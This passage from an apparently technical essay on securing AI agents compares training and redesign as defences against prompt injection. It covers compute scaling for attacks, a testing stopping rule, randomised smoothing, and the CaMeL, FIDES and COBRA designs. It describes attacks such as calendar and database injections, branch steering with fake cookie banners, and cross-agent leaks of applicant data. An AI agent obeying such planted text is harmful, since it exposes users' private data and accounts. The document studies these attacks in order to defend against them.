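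They then asked how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate. Over the range they tested, the relation looks roughly like

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1 .$$

With $s=0.5$, for instance, quadrupling the defender's computation would only double the computation the attacker needs. The exponent was below 1 at every model size on the spam task, so the attacker gained an advantage if both sides doubled their computation. Larger models took more computation to attack, and if that trend continued, defence could eventually require less computation than attack. But training against attacks at the end of the prompt did not reliably make models of any size resistant to attacks at the start.

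These models were small by current standards, and the exponent doesn't compare the total compute used by the designer and the attacker. The designer trains the model once, while the main attack in this study had to start again for every piece of text.

The DeepMind results are newer, but Kurakin and colleagues don't report how much computation went into each defence, so nobody can calculate an exponent from them. They do show both attackers and defenders improving. Against the Argon attacker with 150 queries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 34% when the attacker was Argon.

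The number of queries doesn't fully describe an attacker's effort. With the same limit on queries, the Argon attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started without stored strategies and couldn't save any, and in 95% when it could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Attempts also vary in how much GPU time they take. Damianakis and Psounis put one attempt at 0.6 GPU-seconds for their program and between 2.9 and 14.5 for three others, with training included, so they compared attackers at equal GPU time.

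### A stopping rule

The designer should write the rule down before testing starts, so that encouraging results can't influence it. A workable version has five steps.

1. Hold out whole groups as well as random examples: some scenarios from every area of use, one entire area, at least one class of attack, an attacker built on another model family, and a second judge. Wallace and colleagues, for example, kept all agentic coding tasks out of GPT-5.6's training on attacks.
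2. State each test attacker's budget: attempts per scenario, computation including training, what it can see, and whether it remembers earlier attempts and scenarios.
3. Set a limit for each area, such as at most 1% of scenarios broken by any test attacker within its budget. To support that limit with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 300 independent scenarios with no break, or about 475 with one.
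4. Freeze the system. Check that each attacker can beat an older, weaker version, then run cross-play, the new attackers and the human tests.
5. Stop if every area meets its limit and no attacker's success is still climbing when its budget runs out.

Repeated testing weakens the rule. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 scenarios without a failure. If the designer tests up to ten such versions, each on new scenarios, and stops at the first pass, the chance of getting a pass is about 40%. A held-out scenario becomes training data once the designer has used it to fix the system, so it must be replaced before the next test.

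The loop should restart if any test attacker exceeds the limit, or if anyone finds even one serious attack of a kind the loop hadn't covered. It should also restart when the system gains a new tool, data source or permission, or when attackers get access to a much stronger model. If a real incident involves something the threat model excluded, the designer has to widen the threat model before restarting the loop.

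## When does redesign do better than further training?

When a test turns up a new kind of attack, the designer can restart the loop and train against it, or change the structure of the system so that no attack of that kind can work. In the two-component game, if the designer stops keeping sensitive data on A, a breach there does no harm. The designer can then always harden B, and the value of the game falls from 0.75 to 0.

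A patch covers its own examples and an unknown range of similar ones, so KataGo's patches still let through an attacker with a larger ring. With a structural change, the designer can define in advance the class of attacks it covers, so nobody needs to search that class again. The search must continue outside that class, because emptying A does not protect an overlooked component such as C.

### A vote among noisy copies

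Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee for image classifiers. A network labels many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how much the image can change without changing that label.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of votes for the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. No change with an $\ell_2$ size below

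$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius $R$ is 0.64. With 99% to 1%, it is 1.16.

The proof is easiest with two labels. When the attacker changes the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$. The designer knows only that the network chooses label A on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. Of all the networks that fit this description, the one that helps the attacker most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that network, A's share of the vote falls to

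$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. Without more information about the network, nobody can prove a larger radius.

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

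| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Certification is also slow because the program has to estimate the vote from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Producing a label without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

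*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a more recent method that is nearly ten times faster, and reports much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the absolute changes to all the values add up to at most 0.5, it reports 86.1%, compared with 69.8% for an earlier method. When they add up to at most 3.0, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2%. But the method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network, so these figures need more caution than certificates that hold for any network.

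A certificate covers only the class of changes it was proved for. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual limit of 4/255 per colour value allows changes with an $\ell_2$ size of up to about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. *Position* (2025) argues in its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

### Keeping planted text out of the plan

Limiting how much an attacker can change an input does little against prompt injection, because the attacker can write a whole email. Designers can instead limit what the text can cause an agent to do. The principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

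In the strictest of the six designs, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, a separate model without tools reads each file and may only answer yes or no to a question such as "Is this an invoice?" Text planted in a file can still get the wrong file included, but it can't make the agent search for other files and send them to an outsider.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, allows more complicated tasks. Willison (2025), who had proposed splitting an agent into two models two years earlier, welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It works in four steps:

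1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to understand untrusted text, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the designer's policy allows the call.

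If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the program reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries and emails the result to the boss's address. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's contents but can't add a second email, because only the planning model writes the program, and that model never reads the calendar. This property is called control-flow integrity.

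### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent because its planning model has to write the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

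On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but had a higher attack success rate. Task completion also depends heavily on the choice of model, so the count of 29 doesn't by itself show how much CaMeL reduces it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, undefended agents completed between 22 and 86 of the same 97 tasks.

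CaMeL's protection against misuse of data depends on policies that someone has to write. Its programming language is also a weakness. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this subset of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) concentrate on policies in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. A policy can then require a trusted source for an email's recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but without them practical attacks got through. Even with FIDES, an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still be able to infer something about the private data that influenced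 those calls.

### Steering an agent down an approved path

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to plan for. It may encounter a login page, a cookie banner or an error message, so the plan needs a branch for each. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The resulting plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

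Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own design. The agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner, which took it to another site. The agent's plan already included closing cookie banners, so the attacker had not added any action. They call this branch steering.

The researchers first tried adding checks. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, which caught some fake banners but missed advertisements that were also disguised in the code. Another used a second model to confirm what the first had detected. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels defeated this check even when the researchers made it strict enough to raise many false alarms.

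In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) changed the structure instead, with a design called COBRA. Before the agent sees any page, COBRA's planning model lists the sites, operations and values each branch may use. A program then checks every web request and tool call against those limits. It doesn't check clicks, because the same click could open a tab or confirm a bank transfer.

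On the benchmark used to test COBRA, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the earlier two-model design and never against COBRA, which kept 97% of that design's success on ordinary tasks. This is a clear, measured case of an attack leading to a structural fix. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the limits in force, so it is a poor test of whether those limits are right. The threat model also assumes attackers can't see the plan or adapt to it.

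### Secure agents in an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap that appears when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asks a main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the database and another sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

The planted text doesn't change the plan of the main agent or the database agent. But the main agent includes the summary in its message to the messaging agent, which treats that message as a request from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore reads the planted instruction and adds the email. The system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity even though each agent has it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such system of two or more agents with an untrusted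 tool if agents can include tool results in their instructions to each other.

One redesign gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. An interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The evaluation ran each model on 949 attacked tasks.

| Model | Undefended | CaMeL in each agent | Separate channels added |
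|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column represents about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, so the drop to zero is weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is that all of those attacks crossed between agents in the way the new channels prevent. On the 112 delegated tasks, the extra restriction lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

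Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, worked on this study and both studies of computer use, so none of the three is an independent test.

### The case for training

These designs can make an agent much less useful. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for the same model in an ordinary agent. The gain in security may also be small for a model that already resists attacks well. GPT-5.5 resisted the attacks in the table above without CaMeL, although those attacks were not adaptive.

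Some tasks also require the agent to act on what it reads. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent can't know which tools to use until it has read the list. If outsiders can add items, a rule that ignores untrusted text would block the user's task, and a rule that accepts it would expose the agent to attack. A trained model can at least judge whether an item looks like something the user would want. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their designs rule out such open-ended work. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

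The specification may also be wrong. CaMeL assumed that an agent could trust its user, which was no longer true once the user was another agent. In COBRA, a language model writes the limits, and the program will enforce a limit even if it is too loose. Some limits also can't be checked reliably. If a shop's checkout request lists only the items, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could show a false one.

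Whether redesign does better than further training depends on how much harm a successful attack can do. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year, each worth 1, and redesign lowers completion by 13.4 percentage points, which loses 1,340 a year. If outsiders make 1,000 attempts a year against a trained model and 0.2% succeed, there are two breaches. A redesign that prevents every breach is then worthwhile if the average breach would do more than 670 in harm. If there are instead 1,000 persistent attackers and 8.5% of them get in, roughly the rate in Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra, the threshold falls to about 16. An agent that only summarises public web pages may never do that much harm, but one that can pay invoices easily could.

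### Using the loop to attack the design

A designer can combine redesign and further training in the same system. Structural limits can protect payments and private files, while training improves the model's judgement wherever it has to act on untrusted text. The loop can then search for mistakes in the limits.

A precise guarantee makes this search easier. In a system like CaMeL, a program can check whether the agent made a call that wasn't in the plan, or whether text from a tool reached a planning model. An attacker could earn a reward for either, even if no harm followed. That would give it more to learn from than a reward for complete success alone, and the designer wouldn't need a language model to judge the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the gap between agents by reasoning about the design, without training such an attacker.

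The designer can also switch off one protection at a time to find out whether each one has any effect. When Zingrillo and colleagues did this, attacks aimed at the missing protection succeeded between 55% and 100% of the time.

Zingrillo and colleagues' tests on WASP, an outside benchmark of attacks on web agents, show how test results can guide both redesign and further training. COBRA at first limited only which sites the agent could contact. It blocked all five attacks that tried to reach another site, but all 14 that misused the approved site succeeded. In one, a user asked the agent to comment on a software project, but planted text made it add an access key instead. When the researchers gave COBRA a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19 attacks without losing any ordinary tasks. Two other attacks depended on the wording of a comment the agent was allowed to post. COBRA can't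 judge wording, so the designer would have to rely on the model's training to stop them.
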